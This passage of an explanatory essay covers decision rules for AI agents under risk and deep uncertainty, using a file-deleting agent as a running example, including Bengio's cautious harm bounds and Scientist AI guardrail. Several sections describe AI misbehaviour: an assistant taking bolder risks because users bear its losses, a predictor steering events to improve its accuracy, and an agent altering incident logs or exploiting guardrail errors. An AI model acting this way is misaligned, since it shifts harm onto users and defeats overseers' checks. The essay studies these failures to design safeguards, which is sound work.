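An agent's incentives can also differ from its user's without anyone intending it. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when they run out of resources. In one example, an assistant earns or loses points for satisfying a user, and it has 10 points and one answer left. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, for an average gain of 7. A bolder answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, for an average gain of 4.5. But the assistant can't lose more than its 10 points, and the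 user bears the rest of any loss. The assistant's own average gains are therefore 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the bolder one, so it gives the bolder one. With many answers left, the same assistant might instead be too cautious, because running out of points would end its chance to earn more.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma also asks whether an agent acts for its individual user or for the developer or regulator who sees the combined results of all its choices. Suppose 10,000 small companies, each worth $60,000, use the same file agent. Option A would cost them about $500,000 in total, and option B about $600,000. The developer might prefer A because its total is lower, but under A about ten companies would lose most of what they own, while under B no company would lose more than $100.

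The total is a good reason for choosing A only if someone spreads the losses across the companies. If the developer charged each company $50 and used the money to compensate the ten, every company would be better off than with B. Without such an arrangement, the agent should follow the risk attitude of the company whose database it might delete.

### Plans that a cautious agent abandons

Critics say that some cautious rules make an agent inconsistent over time. Suppose that on Monday the company plans what the agent should do if it meets a folder that it has to clear by method A or method B. There is a 1% chance that such a folder turns up this week. Taking that into account, on Monday A has a 0.001% chance of costing $50,000 and B has a 0.6% chance of costing $100. The average loss in the worst 1% of cases is $50 with A and $60 with B, so A is the better plan by conditional value at risk.

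On Wednesday, the folder turns up. The figures are now $5,000 for A and $100 for B, so the agent switches to B, although it has learned only that the situation it planned for has arisen. An agent that uses risk-weighted expected utility with *r*(*p*) = *p*² also switches from A to B. Its figures are $1.00 for A and $1.20 for B on Monday, and about $100 and $84 on Wednesday. Such an agent might pay on Monday to commit itself to A and pay again on Wednesday to undo the commitment.

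Diminishing utility avoids this because the 1% chance scales down both options equally, as the independence axiom requires. Someone who prefers the other rules can reply that the agent should judge a whole plan at the start and then keep to it. That is easier for software than for people, since the developer can write the plan into the agent's policy. But someone has to decide when the plan starts, and that can change what the agent does. The file agent deletes the folder at once if the plan is judged from Monday, but uses the archive if it is judged from Wednesday.

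Under many rules, a cautious agent that turns down a single good gamble would accept a long series of them, because the results average out. Constant absolute risk aversion never leads to this reversal, which Thornley and MacAskill count as an advantage. Under it, an agent that dislikes each of several independent gambles also dislikes all of them together.

That consistency is expensive over many choices. If an agent with an *α* of 0.01 is offered 1,000 choices between a certain $39 and a 50% chance of $100, it takes the $39 every time and ends up with $39,000. Gambling every time would bring in about $50,000, with less than a one in a billion chance of ending up below $39,000.

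## Setting a cautious limit when several theories fit the evidence

All the rules so far, cautious or not, start from a single set of probabilities. But the same evidence can fit several theories, and the theories may give very different odds of harm. Suppose the file agent finds a batch of folders that nobody seems to have opened for a year, and three theories could explain them:

| Theory | Posterior | Odds of loss per deletion | Posterior × odds |
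|---|---|---|---|
| The folders are left over from finished projects | 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.007% |
| A few of them hold data for a yearly report | 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| A live program reads some of them without changing the date of last use | 0.05 | 3% | 0.15% |

A theory's posterior is its probability given the evidence. It is proportional to the theory's prior (its probability before the evidence came in) multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the theory is true.

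The last column adds up to the average odds of loss, about 0.18%. That is below the company's 0.4% threshold, so the agent deletes the folders and expects to earn $109 on each. But more than four-fifths of the average comes from a theory with a posterior probability of only 5%. If that theory is true, each deletion loses $1,300 on average.

If the posteriors are right, the average is still the correct number for a company that maximises expected value. But the average doesn't show how bad the outcome could be, because whichever theory is true applies to the whole batch. With 1,000 folders, there is a 5% chance that the company should expect to lose about 30 databases and take a net loss of $1.3 million.

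*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee of equally wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates can understate a danger that only the correct member recognizes. The committee can't understate the risk if it acts on its most alarming estimate. But real theories are not equally credible, and the most alarming one may hardly fit the evidence. The paper therefore proves two limits based on the most alarming theory that is still plausible.

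### A limit for independent observations

The simpler limit applies when observations are independent and all come from the same source. The agent multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its odds of harm, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's odds of harm as its limit. In the table, the third theory has the highest product, so the limit is 3% and the agent refuses.

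The proof assumes that the agent can list its theories, that no two of them make identical predictions, and that the true one has a prior above zero. Under these conditions, the true theory's posterior approaches 1 as observations accumulate, so from some point on it is higher than any other. Call the theory that the agent picks *c*. Because *c* has the highest product,

posterior(*c*) × harm(*c*) ≥ posterior(truth) × harm(truth)

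Once the truth has the highest posterior, replacing posterior(*c*) with posterior(truth) on the left does not make that side smaller, so the inequality still holds. Dividing both sides by posterior(truth) leaves harm(*c*) ≥ harm(truth).

The agent can't determine from the proof when it has enough evidence, and until it does, the limit can be too low. If the third theory were true but had a posterior of only 0.5%, its product would be 0.015%. The second theory's product would be higher, so the limit would be 0.1% when the real odds of harm were 3%.

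### A limit for observations that depend on one another

An agent's observations usually aren't independent, because what it looks at next depends on what it has already found. In the paper's method for this case, the agent ranks its theories from most to least probable and chooses a caution setting α between 0 and 1. It keeps a theory if that theory's posterior probability is at least α times the combined posterior of the theory and all those ranked above it. The limit is the highest odds of harm under any theory it keeps.

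With α at 0.1, the second theory stays because 0.25 is more than 0.1 × 0.95. The third is dropped because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1, so the limit is 0.1% and the agent deletes. With α at 0.04, the third theory also stays, so the limit is 3% and the agent refuses.

The guarantee depends on how small α is. Let δ be the chance of failure that the company will accept. If

α < δ × prior(truth)

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the limit is never below the true odds of harm, however long the agent runs.

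The proof follows a quantity *W*, which is 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. After an observation *z*, Bayes' rule gives

new *W* = *W* × (average probability of *z* over all theories) / (true theory's probability of *z*)

The expected new *W* is the sum of its values for each possible *z*, weighted by the true theory's probability for that *z*. The weights cancel the denominator and leave *W* times a sum of average probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so *W* doesn't rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a share has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times today's price, because otherwise people could expect a profit by buying now and selling then. In the same way, the true theory's posterior has at most a chance δ of ever falling below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than δ times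 the prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list, and the highest odds on the list are at least as high as its own.

Strong guarantees require a very small α. If the three theories started with equal priors of one third, the failure rate could still be just over 30% with an α of 0.1, and just over 12% with an α of 0.04. For 99% confidence, α has to be below 0.0033.

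The agent can still gain permission to act at that setting. If it asks an employee about the next 100 folders, at a cost of $20 per folder, and all of them are safe to delete, the third theory's posterior probability falls to 0.26%. The agent can then drop that theory, which lowers the limit from 3% to 0.1%.

This works because there are only three theories. A general-purpose AI system would need a vast number of theories, most with tiny priors. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio suggests a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to describe a theory. A theory that takes 30 bits would have a prior of about one in a billion, and 99% confidence would require an α of about one in 100 billion. The agent would then have to allow for almost any theory the evidence had not completely ruled out, which might include the theory that the planted note from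 the earlier example is true and deleting the folder will set off a disaster. Choosing α is also partly guesswork, because nobody knows the prior of the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

The limit is also sensitive to small changes in α. In the three-theory example, an α of 0.051 gives a limit of 0.1%, and an α of 0.049 gives 3%.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested both limits on a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown rewards. The agent had ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features counted, and an action's average reward was the number of those features it had. The agent first treated all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely, then updated its beliefs after each reward.

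If a reward exceeded a certain level, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. That level was close to the best action's typical average reward, so the actions with the highest rewards were also the most dangerous. An episode lasted up to 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail blocked every action whose estimated odds of causing an explosion were above a threshold. If it blocked all ten actions, the episode ended.

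The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at several thresholds. The ideal guardrail, which had access to the hidden list, nearly eliminated deaths at strict thresholds. It did not do so at a threshold of 10%, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of dying.

With α close to 0, the dependent-data limit kept so many theories that it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. This riskier behaviour earned more, but at the 10% threshold early deaths began to reduce the total reward. Although the observations violated its assumptions, the independent-data limit was about as strict as the dependent-data limit with a low α.

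Intermediate values of α did about as well as averaging over the theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. So this experiment gives no reason to prefer the cautious limit to the average. However, the conditions were close to ideal for averaging, because the researchers drew the hidden lists from exactly the distribution the agent assumed. The limit should be most useful when the priors are wrong, which the experiment did not test.

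The share of correct limits can be misleading. With a high α, the limit was at or above the true odds far more often than the theory guarantees, but it was usually too low for actions with a 50% chance of an explosion. Most of the correct limits were for less dangerous actions, where an error would have mattered less.

### The Scientist AI predictor

To use such limits in practice, an agent needs a way to estimate posteriors for real questions. LawZero, a nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, has a design called the Scientist AI that would train a neural network to estimate them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the design's central part, a predictor that receives a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The file agent could give it the statement "the company permanently loses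 a needed database within 90 days", with the deletion as context.

Before training, the developers would convert ordinary text into records of who said what. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proofs would count as facts. If an employee wrote that nobody uses a folder, the training data would record only that the employee wrote it. The predictor would then have to estimate whether the claim is true as part of explaining why the employee made it. The agent could later ask whether anyone uses the folder, rather than what an employee would say about it. The paper sets requirements for this conversion but doesn't provide a finished method.

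During training, developers would score the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past records. They could not reward it for what happens after people read its answers, or choose between versions on that basis. This rule is meant to remove any incentive for the predictor to influence events. A predictor rewarded for its future accuracy could raise its score by scaring staff out of deleting anything, because events would then be easier to predict.

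The paper illustrates the danger with a number that goes up or down by 1 at each step. If the published forecast puts the chance of a rise between 25% and 75%, that forecast becomes the actual chance. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 10 while remaining accurate, by forecasting a probable rise whenever the number is below 10 and a probable fall whenever it is above.

To rule this out, Bengio and colleagues define a condition called consequence-invariance. Swapping up and down would not change how the future looks in advance, so a predictor that meets the condition must give mirror-image answers and can't favour 10 over −10. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The researchers require the training process to be symmetrical in this sense, but acknowledge that this is hard to verify from the predictor's behaviour.

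### A guardrail on the excess risk

The Scientist AI guardrail compares the risk of an action with the risk of abstaining, for reasons that an earlier section explained. It measures the difference in log-odds. If *p* is the probability of harm with the action and *b* the probability without it,

excess = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − ln(*b* / (1 − *b*))

The guardrail blocks the action if the excess reaches a threshold. It uses the average over theories rather than the most alarming plausible theory, so the other theories can still outweigh a minority one. The designers would offset this by setting the threshold conservatively.

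The logarithm also makes the guardrail respond to ratios. Suppose that leaving one of the three-theory folders alone carries a 0.01% risk of loss. Deleting it raises the average risk to 0.18%, an excess of 2.9. When the disks were almost full, clearing a folder raised the risk from 0.9% to 1.1%, an excess of 0.2. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the first deletion, which adds $86 to the expected loss, and allow the second, which adds $100. It therefore allows larger increases in risk where the risk is already high than where harm is normally rare. That may suit a catastrophe that should almost never happen, but it doesn't minimise the company's expected losses.

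### What the safety theorem assumes

Bengio and colleagues' main theorem concerns a predictor that has errors which help a harmful outcome past the guardrail. They call a predictor dangerous if its guarded answers, over the whole deployment, raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a set limit compared with never answering. The ideal posterior, which the predictor is trained to approximate, is the judge of this. The theorem is

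chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

Randomly initialised predictors can be grouped by training loss, which measures how far they are from the ideal posterior. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. If *R* is at most one in a billion and *C* is at most 1,000, the chance that the trained predictor is dangerous is at most one in a million.

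The proof is short. In each group, the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most *C* × *R*, so the overall share, a weighted average of the groups' shares, can't be higher. The theorem is therefore only as strong as the case for thinking *C* and *R* are small, and nobody can calculate either directly.

The argument for a small *R* is that some harms require many coordinated errors. The paper describes a hypothetical chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 critical replies to each user. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper gives this figure only to convey a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence. I doubt real errors would be close to independent, because a network that had failed to learn how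 gradual influence works could make all 10,000 errors for that same reason.

The case for a small *C* is that training contains no signal that favours harmful outcomes, so training could make dangerous predictors more common only by accident. Researchers could test both claims by training many networks and searching for dangerous ones at each level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none would not prove it.

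The theorem also leaves out much of what could go wrong:

- Honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power are outside its scope, and so is the question of whether the data reveal the danger at all.
- It doesn't cover people who misuse an honest predictor, malicious inputs, or several predictors that interact.
- It takes the ideal posterior as its standard, so the designers must separately show that a guardrail using that posterior would be safe over a whole deployment. Many small risks could each pass the guardrail and still add up to a large one.

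The first gap matters most for the file company, because one underestimate is enough to lose a database, with no coordination needed. The theorem is about a predictor that systematically advances a harmful plan, while the company's more ordinary problem is a predictor that is wrong about one folder.

### Whether the predictor needs a model of the future

The predictor returns a probability without describing what would happen, but it has to represent how actions lead to harm in order to judge an action that nobody has tried. In Bengio and colleagues' framework, each theory is a causal model that relates every fact to its causes. The design also requires future events to follow mechanisms that already operated in the past, so that what the predictor learns from old disk failures applies to new ones.

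The predictor can return a number in a single step, like the outcome predictor described earlier. It can also use a component called the Explainer, which suggests other statements that would help answer the question. The predictor estimates the probability of each statement and averages over the possibilities. For example, the Explainer might suggest "a live program reads this folder". If the probability of that is 2%, and the odds of loss are 9% when it is true and 0.02% when it is false, the average odds of loss are about 0.2%.

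Some of the useful statements will be about the future, such as whether staff will notice a failure before the holding area empties. Predicting a few statements like this is a much smaller task than forecasting a trajectory, but the predictor still needs an at least implicit, partial model of the future. Its answer will be wrong if that model is wrong about something that affects the harm. It also has to model the effects of its own answers, because staff will react to them.

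A commenter in the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier paper on the same design, warns that a powerful predictor will probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something like lasting goals could arise wherever its model of the world is wrong. Bengio and colleagues accept that the predictor will model agents and its own influence, but reply that predicting a consequence is different from being trained to bring it about. Avoiding such training removes the most obvious source of goals, but whether goals could still arise by accident depends on the unproven values of *C* and *R*.

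### When the true theory is missing

Both cautious limits can fail badly if the true theory has no prior weight. The 2024 paper gives an example with a coin. Suppose an agent considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads 70% of the time or 30% of the time, and the coin is actually fair. The agent never settles on either theory. Whenever heads are ahead by ten, it favours the 70% theory by about 4,800 to 1, and whenever tails are ahead by ten, it favours the 30% theory by the same ratio. If heads meant harm, the agent would at times be almost certain that the risk was 30% when it was 50%.

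Bengio considers a missing theory the most serious kind of error. Treating a false theory as plausible makes the agent too cautious, and slightly inaccurate probabilities can be corrected with more training. But a network that gives a good theory almost no probability will almost never generate it, so nothing alerts the developers to the gap. He proposes searching more widely than the network's estimates would suggest, and making sure the network considers every theory in the scientific literature. Then, if any plausible human theory predicted harm, the system would too.

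That would help with harms that scientists have thought about, but it would help the file company less, because the danger there may come from a script that one employee wrote and never documented.

### Computing the posteriors

Posteriors can't be computed exactly for any realistic set of theories. The proposal is to train a neural network to estimate them, since more computing power can bring the estimates closer to the exact values even without more data. But the dependent-data limit also requires the list of theories that pass the α test, which is much harder to approximate than the posterior alone, according to the 2024 paper. For example, an agent that draws 100 theories at random from the posterior has a 37% chance of missing a theory whose posterior is 1%.

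Bengio suggests a better search, in which the agent assumes that the action caused harm and then asks which theory would best explain it. In the three-theory example, an ordinary random draw produces the third theory 5% of the time, but if the agent assumes a loss before drawing, that rises to 82%. People do something similar when they imagine that a plan has failed and ask what went wrong.

A network may also fail to use everything it has learned. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the predictor's answers may omit some of its knowledge but won't be lies. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has learned.) This is less reassuring when the harm is rare, because a predictor that misses a warning sign in one folder might give the usual estimate of 0.2%, and the agent would go ahead with the deletion.

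Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guarantees require training a model from scratch. Adapting an existing model would be cheaper and might make it more honest, but the mathematics behind the guarantees would no longer apply.

### Saying what counts as harm

The 2024 paper assumes that someone has defined the harm and that the data contain information about it. Bengio says it is essentially impossible to write a formula for harm in matters that involve people and society. He would describe the harm in ordinary language and let the predictor consider several interpretations. If the interpretations disagree, the estimated probability of harm moves away from zero and the guardrail is more likely to refuse.

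Averaging across interpretations works only if the worrying one gets enough weight. Suppose a deletion has a 0.01% chance of harm on the usual interpretation of "a needed database" and a 5% chance on a broader one. If the broader interpretation has a weight of 10%, the average is about 0.5% and the company's guardrail blocks the deletion. At a weight of 5%, the average is about 0.26% and the guardrail allows it.

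Records of harm can also mislead. One theory might define harm as lost data, and another as an incident log entry that reports lost data. While the log is accurate, the evidence fits both theories equally well. If an agent learned to alter the log, the new entries would favour the second theory, even though it is wrong. With a small enough α, the cautious limit keeps both theories in consideration until the agent learns to do this. If the first theory also counts altering the log as harm, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt.

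### Agents that exploit the predictor's errors

An agent may learn to propose actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Bengio accepts that no guardrail can withstand a completely adversarial agent. He would train the agent and the guardrail together as one network, and keep the agent from optimising in areas where the risk estimates are unreliable. The predictor would also estimate its own margin of error, and the guardrail would reject actions where that margin is too wide. None of these measures fully applies to a guardrail added to an existing agent, which is the first use Bengio has in mind.

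In Bengio's plan, an agent built from the predictor would take the action it rates most likely to achieve a user's goal safely. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the project, if it succeeded, would run into the same alignment failures as other AI agents. The 2026 theorem does not cover the agent, though Bengio expects that similar mathematics will.

*AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and operational controls. One such control is the limit suggested earlier on the agent's permissions, which would work even if all three theories were wrong.

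## Deciding when no probability can be trusted

The cautious limits in the last section still need a posterior for every theory. Sometimes nobody can supply one, because the case is unlike any on record or because experts' estimates differ a hundredfold. People have developed decision rules for these cases, and planning methods that need no odds.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) sorted probabilities into three kinds. A gambler can calculate the odds of a die roll from the die's shape, and an insurer can find the odds of a house fire by counting past fires. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there are too few similar cases, and has to rely on an estimate. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and kept the word "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind. He accepted that the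 difference is one of degree, since no case is completely unlike every other. He also observed that the manufacturer's decision depends on two judgements, the estimate itself and how far to trust it.

Expected utility leaves little room for the second judgement, as Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued. In his best-known example, an urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one marble, and you can bet on its colour:

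| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Blue | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Blue or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", choosing the bet with known odds each time. No probabilities fit both choices. The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue. The second implies that blue is more likely than red, since yellow pays in both of those bets.

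Not everyone avoids unknown odds. Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that when there are ten possible colours instead of two, people tend to bet on an urn with unknown contents over one with known contents. Some people may also avoid the unknown urn because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has fixed it, and an ordinary expected-value calculation can allow for that possibility.

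The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls a prospect ambiguous if people know the probabilities of its outcomes only partly or not at all. Under deep uncertainty, people may also disagree about which model of the world is right or be unable to list everything that could happen.

### Sets of probabilities

An agent can use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. For Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is one third and the probability of blue is anything from zero to two thirds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. When evidence comes in, every member updates by Bayes' rule.

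Suppose the file agent finds a folder in a format it has never seen and can say only that the odds of loss are between 0.1% and 1%. The expected value of deleting the folder then ranges from a gain of $150 to a loss of $300, so whether deleting is better than refusing depends on where in that range the true odds lie. Asking an employee is worth between $178 and $179.80 after subtracting its $20 cost. Asking is the best option at every probability in the range, so the agent can ask without a better estimate.

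The unanimity rule ranks one option above another only if it is better according to every member of the set. If the employee is away, the rule can't rank deleting and refusing. It therefore gives up completeness, one of the axioms behind expected utility.

Sets of probabilities can also respond strangely to evidence. If an agent's set for a theory includes every probability from 0 to 1, the agent can't learn from evidence about that theory. Updating leaves probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged, and the probabilities in between still cover the whole range afterward. The usual remedy is to start with a slightly narrower set.

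New information can widen a set of probabilities. Suppose you know nothing about whether a claim is true, so your set includes every probability for it from 0 to 1. A friend who knows the answer covers the markings on a fair coin, then writes the correct word, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. Before the toss, the probability of heads is exactly one half. The coin lands with "true" facing up, which means it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. The probability of heads now equals the probability of the claim, so its range has widened from one half to everything from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this dilation, and they disagree about whether it is a flaw or a fair reflection of how little you know about the claim.

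### One release decision under several rules

Suppose a company has to decide whether to release a new AI system to everyone, release it in stages or keep it back. The system might work as intended, cause minor trouble or cause serious harm. The first three columns give the payoffs in millions of dollars, with harm to other people included:

| Plan | Works as intended | Minor trouble | Serious harm | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected value |
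|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 40 | −200 | −200 | 200 | 76 |
| Staged release | 70 | 50 | −20 | −20 | 30 | 62.5 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Maximin picks the plan whose worst payoff is highest, which is no release. Minimax regret measures how far each payoff falls below the best one available in the same scenario. If the system works as intended, staged release earns 70 when full release would have earned 100, so its regret is 30. The rule then picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which is staged release. If the company gives the three scenarios probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, full release has the highest expected value.

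Each rule therefore picks a different plan from the same payoffs. Maxmin expected utility, which Gilboa and Schmeidler formalized in 1989, is a compromise. The agent takes a set of probabilities, calculates every plan's expected utility under each one, and picks the plan whose lowest expected utility is highest.

For example, suppose the company's advisers agree on 15% for minor trouble but put the probability of serious harm, *q*, anywhere between 1% and 20%. Then

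expected value of full release = 91 − 300*q*

expected value of staged release = 67 − 90*q*

In the worst case for both options, *q* is 20%, full release is worth 31 and staged release is worth 49, so the company releases in stages. The rule is the same as maximising expected value if the set contains only one probability, and the same as maximin if it contains every possible probability.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the maxmin expected utility rule by weakening the independence axiom. Their version requires an agent's preference between two options to stay the same after both are mixed with a third, but only if the third is a guaranteed outcome. They added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which requires an agent that is indifferent between two gambles to like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. An agent satisfies these and a few standard axioms if and only if it follows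 the rule for some utilities and some set of probabilities.

### What is wrong with each rule

Calculating expected value here requires a number nobody has. Full release is better than staged release only if *q* is below about 11.4%, and the advisers can't say whether it is 5% or 15%.

Maximin avoids that problem by ignoring everything in the table except each option's worst payoff. If staged release could earn $1 billion and lose at most $1, maximin would still favor no release. The result also depends on which scenarios someone thought to include. Suppose the company adds a fourth scenario, in which a disease spreads that the system would have helped contain. In that scenario, no release loses 50, while staged release earns 40 and full release earns 60. The worst payoff for no release falls to −50, so maximin now favors staged release.

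Adding an option that nobody would take can change which option is best under minimax regret. Suppose an engineer suggests releasing the system without its safeguards, with a payoff of 280 if it works as intended, 0 if there is minor trouble and −1,000 if there is serious harm. The company rejects this at once. But the best payoff in the first scenario is now 280, so the largest regret for staged release rises to 210, while that for full release stays at 200. A company using minimax regret would therefore switch to full release.

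The choices an agent makes under maxmin expected utility depend heavily on which set of probabilities it uses. Hill describes an urn of black and white balls whose contents are completely unknown. If the set includes every possible mixture, the agent values a bet on black less than the same bet on an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones. That seems far too cautious. The agent could use a narrower set, such as chances of black from 40% to 60%, but then it isn't clear whether the set reflects what the agent knows or how much uncertainty it will tolerate. Hill points out that this is awkward for public decisions, where experts are supposed to supply the facts and society the values.

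The rule can also lead an agent to turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose an agent is offered two bets on a coin of unknown bias. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Each has a worst-case expected value of −$10, so an agent that considers them one at a time refuses both, although together they always pay $5. Judging the bets as a single plan solves this, as it did for the risk rules that changed their choice between Monday and Wednesday, but the agent has to know about the second bet when it decides on the first.

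### Robust decision making

All these rules start with a finished list of plans and scenarios, but drawing up that list is much of the work. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making, a method for drawing it up with a computer. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts this method with using models and data to describe a best-estimate future. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous for problems such as climate change.

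A conventional analysis first predicts future conditions and then looks for the best plan. Robust decision making reverses the order:

1. Propose a plan and decide what would count as failure.
2. List the things nobody can predict and give each a wide range.
3. Simulate the plan under many combinations of these assumptions, often thousands.
4. Search the runs that failed for the conditions they have in common.
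5. Change the plan to deal with those conditions, and test it again.
6. Compare the remaining plans, and ask how plausible the conditions are that would defeat each one.

Suppose the file company plans to move old folders to the 30-day holding area before deleting them. It doesn't know how many of the folders contain a needed database, but the share could be as high as 5%. It also doesn't know how many mistakes staff will catch in time, which could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The plan fails if it loses money, which happens when more than 0.4% of clean-ups cause a permanent loss.

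If the company tests evenly spaced combinations, the plan fails in about 61% of them. In about two-thirds of the failures, more than 2% of the folders contain a needed database and staff catch fewer than 80% of mistakes. Every combination that meets both conditions fails. The company might therefore try a 90-day holding period, which costs $20 more per folder but lets staff catch between 80% and 98% of mistakes. With this change, the plan fails in about 30% of combinations.

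These percentages are not odds of failure, because they depend on the ranges the company chose and nobody has said that all combinations are equally likely. But the company no longer needs a probability for every combination. It only has to judge whether 2% of its folders could really contain a needed database, which is easier.

Robust decision making needs a simulator, just as forecasting does, because each run is a trajectory or a summary of many. But nobody has to estimate how likely the runs are. The simulator may use probabilities inside a run, such as how often disks fail, without anyone assigning probabilities to the assumptions behind that run. An outcome predictor, by contrast, gives the odds of a harm without any trajectories. Like any method that relies on a simulator, robust decision making misses failures whose causes the simulator leaves out.

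### Info-gap analysis

Info-gap analysis starts from a best estimate and asks how wrong it could be before the plan stops being good enough. Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* traces the method to work on the reliability of mechanical structures. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on Robustness and Opportuneness*, teaches it through two measures. The first is

robustness = the largest error *h* at which the plan still meets its target, however the error falls within *h*

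Suppose the company's best estimate of the probability of serious harm is 5%, and it needs an expected value of at least 40. Full release meets this target if the true probability is at most 17%, so its robustness is 12 percentage points. Staged release meets it up to 30%, so its robustness is 25 points. The company should release in stages, although full release looks better at the best estimate.

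The choice reverses when the target rises above about 57. If the company needs 70, staged release can't reach it at any *q*, while full release can tolerate an error of 2 points. The company can therefore use the analysis to see what it would have to give up to be safer against its own mistakes, without putting a probability on the size of those mistakes.

The second measure, opportuneness, concerns pleasant surprises. Full release can reach an expected value of 85 if the estimate is 3 points too high, but staged release can never reach it.

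Info-gap's critics doubt that this works under deep uncertainty. *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011) describes the method as a simple case of maximin and argues that vast regions of uncertainty may have no effect on its results. In the example, the analysis of full release stops at 17%. That is reasonable if the 5% estimate is roughly right, but deep uncertainty implies that it is little more than a guess, in which case a plan's performance near 5% may reveal little about how it would do in reality.

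### Plans that adapt and steps that can be undone

A company can also make a plan that lets it change course later. The textbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* covers two methods for adaptive planning and one for valuing flexibility, along with robust decision making and info-gap theory.

An adaptive plan begins with a first step and a list of the assumptions it depends on. For each assumption, the planners choose a signpost, which is something they can watch, and a trigger, which is the value at which they will act, and they prepare the response in advance. For example, the file company could begin with 1% of its folders and count how often staff have to restore something from the holding area. It could set the trigger at ten restorations per 1,000 folders, which suggests about one permanent loss if staff catch nine mistakes in ten. At that point, it would stop the agent and have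 an employee approve each deletion.

Nobody has to know beforehand how likely a trigger is to use it in a plan, but the warning has to come before the damage, and someone has to respond to it. A trigger based on how often backups are restored, for example, would give no warning of a lost encryption key, which would make every backup useless without causing any restorations.

A reversible step leaves room to adapt. Suppose the AI company learns during a staged release which scenario it is in, and can then expand if the system works as intended. That would raise the payoff in the first scenario from 70 to 95. With the earlier probabilities, the expected value rises from 62.5 to 82.5, so the option to expand is worth $20 million, and staged release is now better than full release by expected value as well as by regret. It has the higher expected value whenever the probability of serious harm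 is above about 1.5%, instead of 11.4%. Both 5% and 15% are above that new threshold, so the advisers no longer need to choose between them.

This doesn't work for irreversible steps. If the company publishes the system's weights (the numbers that make up the model), people will copy them, and withdrawing the originals will change very little.

### The dispute over the odds of an AI catastrophe

Governments face a version of the release decision when they consider whether AI could cause human extinction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also helped to write the case against predictive optimization, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no existing estimate is good enough to use. They consider three ways to justify a probability:

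1. A forecaster can count similar past events, but nothing in history is similar enough to extinction by AI.
2. A forecaster can calculate the odds from a theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts show how often large ones should occur. There is no comparable theory of AI progress and how people will govern it.
3. A forecaster can rely on judgement, but people's judgements differ enormously.

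In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100. The experts' median estimate was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

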